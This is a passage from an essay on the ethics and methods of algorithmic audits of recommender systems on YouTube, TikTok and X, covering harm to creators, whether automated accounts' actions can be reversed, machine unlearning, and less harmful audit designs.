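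Bell (2026) reported in *X is testing a tool* that, in August 2026, X was testing a feature that shows users whether their posts have been "shadowbanned". Creators may soon be able to use it to rule out shadowbanning as an explanation for lost reach. However, a post that ranks lower because X predicts that people won't want it may not count as restricted, in which case the feature would not reveal the kind of loss that negative feedback might cause.

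### Pushing one creator down and lifting another

Disliking a creator's video is arguably no worse than liking her rival's, because a homepage has a limited number of places and a video that gains one displaces another. A creator who loses a hundred viewers is equally badly off whichever button the automated account pressed.

On balance, directly demoting a video seems worse than promoting one, mainly because it concentrates the harm. If an audit promotes one video and so takes a hundred viewers from fifty competitors, each loses an average of two, and none is likely to notice. If it demotes one video, a single creator loses all hundred. A dislike also records a rejection that no viewer made. Promotion could be just as bad in a small field, where the favoured video has only two or three competitors.

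The objection that negative feedback unfairly deprives a creator of viewers assumes that she has some claim to them, which is open to doubt. Viewers don't owe creators their attention, and a platform could not rank videos if every creator had a right to be recommended. A creator who drops in the ranking therefore loses an advantage she had no right to keep. But platforms encourage people to make a living from recommendations, and creators often have no other practical way to reach strangers.

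A creator may have no right to be recommended, but she may still have a right that nobody feed the recommender false evidence against her, and this narrower claim is easier to defend. A job applicant likewise has no right to the job but can object if a stranger sends the employer a false reference. The creator's claim is against the researchers rather than the platform. It means that researchers need a reason for using an artificial dislike, though not every such dislike is a serious wrong, since one that makes no difference does little damage.

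Mozilla largely respected this claim in its study. Volunteers pressed "Stop Recommending" because they did not want the video, so the rejections were genuine, even if the extension sometimes sent a different signal from the one a volunteer would have chosen. Relying on volunteers gave Mozilla less control over what people watched between clicks.

### Channels chosen for their politics

Liu and colleagues picked their channels by political and religious outlook. There is a good argument for this, because people worry about whether YouTube lets them escape extremist videos, and a test on cooking videos might not answer that question. Controls do not work equally well on every topic. When Kaplan and colleagues' accounts went from skipping a topic to watching it again, the topic came back in all five runs for cooking but in only two of five for sports betting.

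The opposing argument is that political speakers need an audience to persuade anyone, and that a public university should be especially reluctant to reduce the reach of people selected for their opinions. Using the same number of accounts for the left and the right, as Liu and colleagues did, protects researchers from a charge of partisanship, but it does not ensure equal effects, because the same number of dislikes affects the side with smaller channels more. Selecting creators by their politics is defensible when the research question depends on it. If researchers only want to know whether a button works, they could start with a less sensitive topic, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

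White nationalist channels are the hardest case. Reducing the audience for racist videos arguably wrongs nobody, including the channels' owners, and may protect the people the videos attack. But nobody has authorised researchers to decide whose speech should spread, and they can misjudge a channel. Two experienced raters in Liu and colleagues' study agreed less on which recommended channels were Alt-Right than on any other topic. Their final agreement score was 0.66, compared with 0.95 for the political right, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also labelled whole channels rather than individual videos, and they note that an Alt-Right channel may sometimes post a music video.

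A creator's own sense of unfair treatment is no better guide. Duffy and Meisner point out that standard definitions of marginality can fit nationalist extremists as well as drag queens, so they narrowed their search for participants after the first interviews.

The audit may have helped the Alt-Right channels more than it harmed them, because each account watched many white nationalist videos before it rejected any. That possibility matters to anyone who would welcome the demotion of these videos.

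## What it means to reverse an audit's actions, and how to check

Artificial dislikes would matter less if researchers could take them back. Liu and colleagues wrote that the effect of their negative interactions was "fully reversed", because each account cleared its YouTube activity at the end of its run. But researchers who say they have reversed an action could be making any of four claims:

- The account sent the undo command, for example by pressing "Like" a second time.
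- The platform changed its record, so the account no longer counts as having liked the video.
- The public count went back, for example from ten likes to nine.
- The world is now as it would have been without the audit.

A platform can receive an undo command and fail to act on it. If it stores an account's list of likes separately from a video's displayed like count, it can also remove a like from the list without correcting the count.

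The last claim can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose a video normally gets 400 views a day, and an audit's dislikes reduce this by 5% for six hours before the accounts withdraw them. The creator loses five views. Withdrawing the dislikes may prevent further losses, but it does not bring back the five viewers, who have watched something else. People may also have responded to the account directly. A creator who gains a follower may follow the account back, and may mind when it unfollows her a week later.

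Undoing an action also creates a new event. If a platform logs everything an account does, the log may contain both a like and its later removal, and a recommender trained on the log could learn from both.

Nobody can restore the world exactly as it was before an audit, but some leftover differences are too small to matter to anyone. Researchers can reasonably aim to leave only differences that small, but then they need evidence of how large the remaining differences are, as well as proof that they undid their actions.

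### What an account can take back

| Action | Reversibility | What researchers can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like or follow | Reversible | Withdraw it with the same button | People's reactions while it lasted; anything the recommender learned |
| Dislike, "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" | Partly reversible | Withdraw the dislike or delete the click from the account's activity | Viewers lost in the meantime; anything the recommender learned |
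| Entry in the watch history | Partly reversible | Delete the entry | The view itself |
| View or watch time | Irreversible | Nothing | The addition to the totals, unless the platform discards it |

A dislike is as easy to withdraw as a like, but it belongs in a lower category because outsiders cannot see its main effect, which is on recommendations, and YouTube shows no public dislike count to confirm the withdrawal.

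Deleting an entry from the watch history changes only the account's own record and does not undo the view. YouTube sometimes removes artificial views, though often after most of the audience has already watched the video.

Liu and colleagues include "Delete from watch history" among the actions they cleared. Reversing a deletion would normally mean restoring the entry, but clearing the account's activity removes the other entries too. This harms nobody, but their clean-up emptied the accounts' records rather than undoing each action.

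### Why deleting a record need not change the recommender

Training a recommender system turns past interactions, such as likes, into numbers called parameters. The trained model uses these to make its predictions, so it does not necessarily look up every past like when it builds a feed.

A very simple recommender might score each video by the share of its feedback that is negative. Suppose a video has 19 genuine pieces of feedback, four of them negative, and an audit adds one dislike. A model trained that night stores a score of 5/20, or 25%. If the account withdraws the dislike in the morning, the record changes, but the stored score stays at 25% until the company retrains the model. It then falls to 4/19, about 21%.

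Computer scientists call the removal of such influence "machine unlearning". Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026), in *ERASE*, define it by comparison with a model that never received the data. Let D be all the training data, D_f the interactions to forget and D_r the interactions that remain. A training procedure A produces the original model, A(D), and an unlearning procedure U modifies it. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

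P(U(A(D), D_r, D_f) ∈ T) = P(A(D_r) ∈ T)

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Exact unlearning would meet the strictest standard of reversal for the model, but it would not undo the influence the model had already had on people.

The surest way to remove an audit's influence from a model is to train a new one from scratch without the audit's data. *Explain, Then Forget* (2026) calls the result the "gold model" and describes producing it as "computationally prohibitive". Faster methods may leave some influence behind, and *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) describes a trade-off between speed and the quality of the removal.

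Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders have millions of users. At these companies, deletion requests affected the model only when the company next retrained it, which happened weekly or monthly. If YouTube worked the same way, keeping interactions brief, as Liu and colleagues did, would be a real safeguard. If a company copies its data for training once a week, a dislike that lasts six hours at a random time has only a 6/168, or about 4%, chance of being included.

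But if the model learns continuously, it could learn from the dislike within minutes. A trace could then last longer if the company keeps updating the old model instead of training a new one from scratch. The argument therefore depends on YouTube's training schedule, which outsiders do not know.

Lubitzsch and colleagues also tested how well seven unlearning methods remove fake clicks. They added spam equal to 1% of the training data, trained recommenders on the mixture, and then removed the spam in batches of 256 fake users. They compared the quality of the recommendations with that of a model retrained without the spam. On one shopping dataset, one method came within 0.02% of the retrained model's quality, while another lost 99.9% of the quality. No method was reliable across all the tasks.

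The benchmark assumes an attacker, who typically has to inject many clicks to influence a recommender much. An audit injects far fewer, so it probably has little influence on the model, but only the platform can remove any influence it does have.

### Checking the account, the counts and the data

The simplest check is to log in again after the clean-up and see whether the action still appears. If the "Like" button is no longer lit and the video has gone from the list of liked videos, the platform has probably changed the record it shows to the account. Researchers should also check before the clean-up that the action appears, because an action the platform never accepted will be missing afterwards too. This check doesn't show whether the video's total likes or the platform's recommendations have changed back.

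Researchers can test whether the total went back down after they withdrew a like by comparing the public counts before and after, but genuine users are adding and withdrawing likes at the same time. If those users' changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that none occurs within t hours is e^(−λt). If researchers read the count just before withdrawing a like and again a minute later, they have a 98% chance of observing only their own effect on a video with one genuine change an hour, and a 37% chance on a video with 60.

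The check therefore works best on videos with little activity, where a stray like also matters most. It may be useless on popular videos, because platforms often abbreviate large counts. The platform may also take longer than a minute to update the total, which gives other users more time to change it.

Researchers in Europe can also request the account's data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. Whether an invented user has this right is debatable, but platforms have supplied data for automated accounts. If a like appears in a copy requested before the clean-up but not in one requested afterwards, the platform has probably deleted it from the data it discloses.

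Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, tested how complete these packages are. They ran one automated account each on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for nearly 30 sessions in late 2024, logged what each account watched and liked, and compared the logs with the packages. TikTok's package contained every view and like, and YouTube's contained 99.5% of the views. Instagram's omitted the videos watched in its Reels feed but listed the likes on them.

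An entry may be missing from a data package for reasons unrelated to reversal. Instagram's packages covered no more than about two weeks of viewing, while TikTok's covered about six months for some users and 15 for others. When Karnam and colleagues compared YouTube packages requested at different times, 12% of the entries in an earlier package were missing from a later one. Most of these were advertisements, and the rest were videos no longer on the platform. YouTube's package also omits likes, which appear in Google's general package. A researcher who requested only the YouTube data could wrongly conclude that no likes were left.

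Requesting data before the clean-up raises its own ethical problem, because the likes may have to stay in place until the data package is ready. Researchers could avoid this by testing the procedure once on their own videos before the audit.

Test videos are also the best way to check dislikes, since a video's uploader can see figures that outsiders cannot. Researchers can have an automated account dislike their own test video and then withdraw the dislike, reading the exact total at each step. A creator who has agreed to help could do the same with an established video. A successful test shows that withdrawing the dislike normally corrects the creator's statistics. A test video cannot show what happens to recommendations, because hardly anyone would come across it even without the dislike. The platform might also treat activity on an almost unwatched video as suspicious, as YouTube did in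 the payment experiment by Marciel and colleagues.

### Testing whether recommendations return to baseline

Another check compares a cleaned account's recommendations with those of accounts that never showed the interest. Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit is a good model for this, although it did not study clean-up. Some of its comparison accounts were new. Others had a history as long as the treated accounts' but had skipped every video, so the researchers would not mistake the effect of an account's age for the effect of an interest in cooking. They also found a way to list an account's next 200 recommended videos without reporting any viewing to TikTok, so the measurement did not change the feed.

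A failure to find a difference is weak evidence if the sample is small. Let b be the share of a feed that concerns the topic anyway, and n the number of recommendations collected from each group. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is then roughly

1.96 × √(2b(1 − b) / n)

In Kaplan and colleagues' study, cooking made up 8.5% of the uninterested account's feed. With that baseline, comparing 50 recommendations per group gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and comparing 400 gives about 4. A cleaned account could therefore show twice the normal amount of cooking and still pass the test with 50. The true margins are wider because an account's recommendations are not independent.

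Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, tested the kind of reset that Liu and colleagues later used. Their audit, in March 2021, examined whether watching videos that debunk conspiracy theories reduces recommendations of videos that promote them. In each of 50 runs, an automated account was to watch 40 promoting videos and then 40 debunking ones on one of five topics. The researchers wanted to reuse accounts instead of creating one for every run, so they first checked whether Google's button for deleting all history reset YouTube's personalisation. They watched five videos by hand on each of a few topics, pressed the button, then compared the homepage, the recommendations beside videos and the search results, and found no carry-over.

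The result is encouraging, but five videos may have been too few. In another preliminary test, Tomlein and colleagues sometimes detected a filter bubble, meaning a feed dominated by one kind of content, after 20 videos, and sometimes only after 30 or more. If five videos barely changed the recommendations, even a faulty reset would have left little behind. Resetting an account that had watched all 80 videos would have been a stronger test.

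Tomlein and colleagues also present the resets as a way to protect other users. They chose videos with at least 1,000 views and reset each account after every round to avoid boosting misinformation. But they checked only the accounts' own recommendations and search results. Ten runs used the same videos, so each video received about ten views that the resets did not remove. For a video with 1,000 genuine views, that is about 1% of the total.

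A feed can also return to baseline without anyone deleting anything. For the 11 September 2001 attacks, videos promoting conspiracy theories initially made up 14% of the recommendations beside videos. That share rose to 43% after the accounts watched videos promoting the theories, then fell to 13% after they watched debunking videos. At that point, the accounts' histories still held 80 more videos than at the start.

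Traces of an old interest might show up only when the account encounters the topic again. That could be why some topics came back when Kaplan and colleagues' accounts started watching them again. TikTok may have kept a record of the earlier interest, or it may have responded only to the new viewing. Researchers could test which explanation is right by playing the same few videos on a cleaned account and a new one. If the topic spreads faster through the cleaned account's feed, the platform has probably kept some record of the old interest.

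Even a perfect return to baseline shows only that the account's own feed has recovered. To learn whether a video the account disliked has recovered its place in other people's feeds, researchers would need the creator's statistics and a comparable video that they had left alone.

The company can see far more than researchers can, including its logs and training data. After an audit, researchers can send the company a list of their accounts and ask it to confirm the withdrawals, discount the views and exclude the accounts from training. The company may refuse, and if it does answer, researchers would have to trust most of what it says. Still, asking takes little effort, and the list gives the company the information it needs to repair effects that researchers cannot undo themselves.

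### The TikTok audit of early 2025

Even establishing what there is to reverse can be hard. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, by Matej Mosnar, Adam Skurla and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, repeated earlier audits, mainly Boeker and Urman's, to see whether their findings still held in January and February 2025.

The researchers ran 17 scenarios on TikTok's website. In all but one, which measured random variation, two new accounts scrolled through the "For You" feed at the same time and differed in one respect: their location, how long they watched certain videos, whether they liked videos or whether they followed creators. Each account was to view 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart, or 1,000 in all. In one scenario, an account liked ten random videos per session, and in another it followed ten random creators. In a third, it liked every video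 whose hashtags matched a list of popular interests such as food, pets and films. About 36% of videos matched in scenarios of this kind, which would mean about 360 likes from one account.

Mosnar and colleagues found that watching influenced the feed more than following did, the opposite of what Boeker and Urman had found in 2021. Their ethics section says that they kept the number of accounts low and focused on popular videos. It also says that after the study they "reverse any action that is reversible", which commits them to sending the undo commands. They do not list the actions they withdrew or report checking the result.

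In five of the eight groups the researchers compared, the average play count fell by about two-thirds between the first 125 videos and the last 125. The later videos may still have been popular, but the defence is weaker for them.

The researchers requested the accounts' data under the GDPR and found that likes and follows were missing for most accounts, although watch histories were almost complete. They found the same gap for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, but likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following did not seem to work on the website even for ordinary accounts.

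These requests tested whether TikTok had recorded the actions, not whether it had deleted them after a withdrawal. There are at least two ways to explain the missing likes:

- TikTok never accepted them. There was then nothing to reverse, and no creator gained a false like.
- TikTok accepted them but left them out of the data package. They could then have affected public counts or recommendations, and their absence from the package would not show that anyone had withdrawn them.

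Mosnar and colleagues take the first possibility seriously and warn that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows made on the website. That would be reassuring for creators but bad for the experiment, which was meant to measure the influence of those actions. But only weeks earlier, Karnam and colleagues' account had also liked TikTok videos through a desktop browser, and all of those likes appeared in its package. So using the website cannot be the whole explanation, unless TikTok changed something in between. Checking the like counts of a few videos with little activity before and after each action would have helped to settle the question.

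Some audit papers do not mention reversal. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts that liked and bookmarked videos. The paper names inflated view and like counts as a risk, but the precautions it lists are running few accounts and collecting only public data.

### When the platform bans an account

TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In some countries, including Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit. The published list of scenarios implies about 42 accounts, so the 20 bans may have affected nearly half of them.

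When a researcher cannot log in to an account, only TikTok can withdraw its likes. TikTok may remove a banned account's likes and follows or leave them in the totals, and Mosnar and colleagues do not report what happened to them. The bans may have prevented few reversals, because most of the 15 later bans affected accounts from scenarios without likes or follows. If the researchers cleaned up promptly, they may also have finished reversing some accounts' actions before the bans. But they could not have kept their promise for any account that still had likes when TikTok banned it.

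Withdrawing likes after each session would limit how many remain if the platform bans the account. An account that gives ten likes in each of four sessions would then leave at most ten behind, instead of 40. But withdrawing a like may weaken the interest whose growth the audit is measuring. Researchers who need the likes to stay can instead keep a list of them and, after a ban, ask the platform to remove whatever is left. Their paper should then state how many interactions they could not withdraw.

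### How much "fully reversed" covered on YouTube

Liu and colleagues have good evidence that their accounts sent the undo commands, because the last step of their published procedure clears each account's activity through Google's My Activity page. However, one of the 140 accounts did not run successfully, and they do not mention whether anyone cleared its activity.

Liu and colleagues have less evidence that the clearing worked. They cite Tomlein and colleagues for the practice, who had tested it after only a few videos and without any dislikes or "Not interested" clicks. Liu and colleagues collected recommendations three times, always before the clearing. A fourth collection after it would have required loading a few more pages and would have shown whether each homepage had returned to its original state.

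Their results include a partial test of whether deleting a watch history restores the feed. In the "Delete" condition, accounts removed 40 videos from their watch histories, which was nearly everything they had watched. The topic's share of the homepage fell to 0% for the Alt-Right, 0% for the political left and 4% for the political right, all below the averages at the start of the audit (2%, 6% and 9%). For antitheism, it was still 24%, compared with 11% at the start. The 24% is 12 of 50 recommendations, so chance could explain much of the gap, and clearing all activity may work better than deleting videos one by one. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that an empty history always restores the feed.

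Liu and colleagues do not report checking whether the dislikes were removed from the creators' videos' totals. Deleting a dislike from an account's activity might not withdraw it from the video. They also did not measure whether YouTube showed the videos to fewer people, either before or after the accounts cleared their activity.

The researchers therefore did not establish that the audit's actions were "fully reversed." They could accurately say that each account cleared its activity at the end of a run, that runs lasted less than six hours on average, and that nobody checked what the clearing changed for creators. This weaker statement would not defeat their ethical argument, which also relies on the small number of interactions per video.

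### A reversal record for three actions

The table uses invented figures to show how researchers could document a clean-up on YouTube. An automated account acts on three little-watched videos whose creators have agreed to take part and share their statistics. In an earlier trial on the researchers' own videos, Google's data package had listed likes and views but not dislikes.

| Step | Like on video A | Dislike on video B | View of video C |
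|---|---|---|---|
| Total beforehand | 9 likes | 2 dislikes | 212 views |
| Action and new total | 10:00; 10 likes | 10:10; 3 dislikes | 10:20; 213 views |
| Undo command | 15:00; pressed "Like" again | 15:10; pressed "Dislike" again | None exists; deleted the history entry at 15:20 |
| Account after a new login | Button unlit; video gone from the liked list | Button unlit | Video gone from the history |
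| Data requested the next day | Like absent | Uninformative, since the package does not list dislikes | View absent |
| Total the next day | 9 likes | 2 dislikes | 213 views |
| Still unknown | Whether the recommender learned from the like | Whether YouTube showed the video to fewer people | Whether the extra view influenced anyone |
| Justified claim | Withdrawn; record and count confirmed | Withdrawn; creator's total confirmed | Not reversed; only the account's history changed |

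The account also had to open videos A and B to reach their buttons, so the researchers should record an irreversible view for each. The totals in this example are unusually easy to interpret. If a genuine viewer had liked video A that evening, the video would have had ten likes the next day, and the researchers would have had to mark the count inconclusive even though the withdrawal had worked.

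## Weighing the harm against what an audit teaches

Researchers cannot undo everything an automated account does, so an audit has to be worth the harm that remains. Liu and colleagues thought theirs was, because all YouTube users stand to gain from knowing how to remove unwanted recommendations. Written out in full, an argument of this kind has five premises:

1. The question matters to the public.
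2. The audit can answer it.
3. No less harmful method could answer it.
4. The researchers have made the harm as small as they can.
5. The answer is worth more than the harm that is left.

If any premise is false, the audit needs a different design or should not go ahead. Auditors' ethics statements tend to focus on precautions, which support only the claim that the harm is small.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

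Most audits address important questions. On X, Morosini and colleagues compared the algorithmic "For You" feed with the "Following" feed, which shows posts in chronological order. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed, polarising posts 32% more common and right-leaning posts 23% more common, while left-leaning posts showed no significant increase. Voters and regulators have good reason to want to know this because people use the platform to follow elections.

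An audit's findings help the public only if somebody acts on them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023) write in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* that outside audits have been crucial in uncovering harms and driving change. One of their examples is the racial bias that ordinary users exposed in the way Twitter cropped pictures. Twitter then ran its own tests of the software and in 2021 began showing most pictures uncropped in its mobile app. Twitter clearly acted on an audit in this case, but the users needed no automated accounts.

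The influence of recommendation audits is easier to see in legislation than in platforms' decisions, because platforms constantly change their systems for their own reasons. According to Imana and colleagues, concern about algorithmic harms and the limits of outside audits prompted proposals to give independent researchers access to platforms' data. The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, includes such a rule.

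Audits can also reveal that a platform's promised changes have not worked. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) describe an example in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*. A 2019 audit found that YouTube recommended more conspiracy videos to accounts that had watched some. YouTube changed its misinformation policies in 2020. Tomlein and colleagues repeated the audit in 2021 and found that recommendations had not improved overall and had become worse on vaccination. Without the second audit, the public would have had only YouTube's word that the new policies worked.

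A single study may contribute little by itself. Imana and colleagues recount that in 2013 a researcher found the first evidence of bias in how online advertisements are delivered. Another team traced such bias to a platform's own algorithms in 2019, and a study first established in 2021 that the algorithms discriminated between equally qualified people. It would be unfair to judge the 2013 study only by what changed that year. But if researchers can count the later benefits of a line of research, they should also count the harm done by all the studies in it.

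But some findings do not last. Boeker and Urman's result about following had reversed when others repeated their audit less than four years later. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* also found that measuring the same feeds differently could lead to completely different conclusions. Some earlier audits had a more basic fault, because their accounts spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching the rest. An audit with this fault may teach nothing, yet it adds as many artificial views as a sound one.

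Researchers who judge whether their own audit is worthwhile also have an interest in publishing it. They can honestly overestimate the benefit, since most people think their own work matters. The wording of ethics statements suggests that they also underestimate the harm. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* states that the study "did not influence the experience of real users", although its accounts watched thousands of videos and nobody measured the effect.

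Before an audit begins, researchers can write down who would act differently depending on the result. Liu and colleagues could have named users and regulators. If "Not interested" worked best, users who wanted to get rid of a topic would know which button to press, and if no button worked, regulators would have grounds to complain. Researchers who can name nobody who would act on the result have a weak case for imposing even a small harm on strangers.

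### Methods that do not need automated accounts

Researchers can answer some questions without injecting any interactions. Users can donate their data, which in Europe they can request from the platform. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* cites a study of data donated by 347 TikTok users, which found that people who followed and liked more had more uniform feeds. These people behaved as they normally would, and the study added nothing to any creator's statistics. However, people who follow many creators may differ from other users in other ways, so donated data cannot easily show that following caused the uniformity. Donors also hand over a record that may reveal their politics, health or sexuality.

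Auditing public feeds is safer still. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied r/popular, a list of trending posts on Reddit. The researchers recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months, then analysed 10,000 of them. A post with twice as many comments as another had about 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Posts near the top also attracted a larger share of toxic or deleted comments. Reddit shows the list in the same order to everyone, so the researchers needed no automated accounts. For the same reason, the method cannot detect personalisation. It also cannot test what happens when a user rejects a topic.

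In a crowdsourced audit, volunteers let researchers run a test through their own accounts. Juneja and colleagues recruited 99 American YouTube users for nine days to measure how much misinformation about the 2020 presidential election YouTube recommended. A browser extension ran 88 searches and opened 45 chosen videos, 15 of which supported false claims of election fraud. It played each video for two minutes and then followed YouTube's automatic suggestions for five steps. Search results contained more videos opposing the false claims than supporting them, but the automatic suggestions led to more misinformation after a supporting video than after a neutral or opposing one.

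The volunteers had real viewing histories, which automated accounts lack. They also took a risk, because the extension could have filled their recommendations with conspiracy videos. The researchers therefore played the videos in background windows, told the volunteers what would happen, and deleted the added history after each three-day stage. They relied on YouTube's assurance that deleted entries no longer affect recommendations. If that assurance was wrong, the volunteers were left with the consequences, though they had at least agreed to take part.

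Replacing automated accounts with volunteers does not by itself reduce the number of artificial views, though. Since 94 volunteers completed all nine days, each of the 45 videos received at least 94 extra playbacks, about 13 times as many as a typical video in Liu and colleagues' audit. The effect on creators was probably small, because the researchers had picked the most viewed videos in each category.

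Platform-supported audits could avoid those views altogether. Imana and colleagues propose that an auditor send the platform a piece of content and a list of people whose age, sex or other traits the auditor knows. The platform uses its algorithm to score how relevant the content is to each person, adds random noise to the scores to protect people's privacy, and returns them. The auditor then compares the groups' scores. For a test of bias in job advertisements, the noise means the auditor needs about four times as many people, and at most 6.34 times as many. Because nobody has to see the content, a larger sample does not harm creators or advertisers.

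An auditor can run such an audit only if the platform cooperates or the law compels it to, and has to trust that the scores come from the system actually in use. The proposal also covers how an algorithm scores content for existing users. To learn what happens after someone presses "Not interested" 40 times, the auditor would also need a way to submit invented histories. Morosini and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which platforms run artificial users in a closed copy of their system. That copy would be the best place to test dislikes, since the tests wouldn't affect any creator's real audience.

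| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show well | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated data | What real people watched and what the platform showed them | Whether one particular action changed the feed | Donors, through loss of privacy |
| Public feed | How a ranking that everyone sees behaves | Personalisation | Hardly anyone |
| Crowdsourced audit | How people with real histories fare when they take a chosen action | The effect of a history that no volunteer has | Volunteers, and creators whose videos the test plays |
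| Platform-supported audit | How the algorithm scores the same content for different people | Anything the platform does not open to auditors | People whose data the platform processes |
| Automated accounts | How a chosen action changes the feed of a chosen kind of user | How closely real people's feeds would follow | Creators, advertisers and other users |

Whether a less harmful method would do therefore depends on the research question. The claim that none would is false for a study of trending posts and fairly strong for a test of YouTube's buttons, although Mozilla showed that volunteers who really want to reject a video can supply the clicks. Mozilla's much lower estimate for "Not interested" suggests that the two methods complement each other. Researchers might use volunteers to measure how well a button works in practice and a few automated accounts to find out why.

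### Less harmful substitutes

When researchers need automated accounts, they can often replace one action with a milder one, and parts of an audit may need no accounts. Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, studied whether Amazon steers customers towards products that spread false claims about vaccines. For much of the study they needed no accounts. They ran 48 searches a day for 15 days without logging in, and found that 10.47% of the results promoted misinformation.

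To study personalisation, they had automated accounts show an interest in particular products, and they made several substitutions to protect sellers and shoppers:

- The accounts put products in the shopping cart instead of buying them and sending them back.
- They marked an existing positive review as helpful instead of writing a false one. Since the accounts had never bought anything, this did not raise the public count of people who found the review helpful.
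- The researchers used automated accounts instead of real people's, so that no customer would be left with recommendations for misleading health products.

The treatment of reviews is a particularly good substitute because the account still sends Amazon a signal while shoppers see no change. Adding a product to a cart is also much better for the seller than buying and returning it, which costs postage and handling. However, the researchers could not draw conclusions about purchases from their results for carts. Accounts that had only clicked on misleading products received more misinformation on their homepages than accounts that had added the same products to a cart. Amazon evidently treats clicks and cart additions differently, so it may treat completed purchases differently again.

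The last substitution shifts risk from volunteers to sellers, while a crowdsourced audit does the reverse. In 2021 Juneja and Mitra judged that real accounts were too easy to contaminate, but two years later they and Bhuiyan used real accounts with safeguards. Both choices are reasonable, because sellers, unlike volunteers, cannot agree to the risk, but they may hardly notice an abandoned cart, while a contaminated feed might affect a volunteer for weeks.

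Researchers who audit advertising need to protect the people who see their test advertisements. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes an audit in which the researchers advertised only real job openings on Facebook, so jobseekers who clicked found an actual vacancy. The researchers could still record which users Facebook chose to show each advertisement, so the precaution hardly limited the audit.

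*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* describes an audit that needed accounts TikTok would treat as left-leaning or right-leaning. The researchers ruled out likes and follows, partly because these would inflate public counts. In a trial, watching political videos alone did not make the feeds political enough, so the accounts searched for well-known political channels by name and then watched their videos. This gave 17 of 20 accounts the intended political feed without adding to any creator's like or follower count.

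The researchers collected lists of recommended videos from the feeds without triggering views. But each of the 20 accounts had already watched 50 videos a day for at least three days, and several needed extra days, so together they added more than 3,000 views. Two of the researchers also opened the recommended videos in another browser to judge their politics, which added some views to those videos. The ten channels that the accounts watched belonged to politicians, broadcasters and commentators with between 162,100 and 14.6 million followers, for whom a few hundred extra views are very unlikely to matter. The audit was probably about as harmless as its authors believed, but mainly because they chose large channels.

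### When caution weakens the findings

Limiting interactions can make an audit's results less reliable. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* calls its estimate conservative, because likes and follows might have produced stronger personalisation. The study's precautions could therefore mislead readers into taking it as proof that TikTok personalises comments only slightly. Morosini and colleagues took the opposite approach on X. They instructed the language model to interact with at least one post in five, so that the algorithm would have enough information to respond to and the result would be more reliable.

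The number of accounts presents the same difficulty. Suppose that researchers expect a topic to make up 20% of one group's recommendations and a different share of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

recommendations in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. If the second share is 30%, n is about 290, or 29 accounts with ten recommendations each. If it is 25%, n is about 1,090, or 109 accounts. Halving the difference that researchers want to detect nearly quadruples the number of accounts, and with it the number of artificial views. In practice they need more, because one account's recommendations resemble one another.

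An audit with too few accounts can be worse than a larger one. If 20 accounts dislike hundreds of videos and the result is too uncertain to use, creators have borne the risk for nothing. Researchers should work out the smallest number of accounts needed to answer the question, then decide whether the harm from that many is acceptable. If it isn't, using fewer accounts doesn't help, because the audit would still cause some harm and could no longer answer the question.

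The audit of X shows how much this can vary within one study. Each account used both feeds and provided its own comparison, so the finding about toxic posts could probably have come from far fewer than 1,120 accounts. But most of the accounts, 840 of them, had a changed age, gender or location to test whether X treats people differently for these traits, and the audit answered this question least well. With 20 accounts in each group, 26 of 252 estimated effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Morosini and colleagues take this as evidence that some effects exist, but they call the analysis exploratory because they cannot say with confidence which ones are real.

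Another common precaution is to use only popular videos. This protects small creators from the audit, but it also keeps researchers from learning how the platform treats small creators. A beginner might want to know whether TikTok gives newcomers a fair chance, or whether one early dislike can end a video's spread, but researchers can't find that out by auditing videos with a million views. If every auditor follows this rule, research will mainly describe how the recommender works for people who have already succeeded.

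Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking small creators to take part or by making their own videos. But creators who volunteer may not be typical, and test videos may not interest anyone. Data from the platform would be safer and more informative for questions about new and obscure work.

### A limit fixed in advance

Auditors usually say afterwards that the harm was small. Political scientists who run experiments during elections face a similar problem, because a leaflet sent for research could change who wins. Slough (2024), in *Making a Difference*, proposes that they calculate beforehand the largest effect an experiment could have on the result, and cancel it if that effect is too large. Few do this now. Slough classified 129 registered experiments and found only two whose written plans discussed the risk of changing a result.

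The calculation assumes the worst about how voters react. Let S be the share of a district's registered voters who receive the leaflet only because of the experiment. In the worst case, all of them would have voted for the likely winner and now vote for the runner-up. Each switch takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the rival, so the gap between them shrinks by 2S. Researchers then forecast the winning margin as a share of registered voters, and find the value M that the margin has a 95% chance of exceeding. They may go ahead only if

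2S < M

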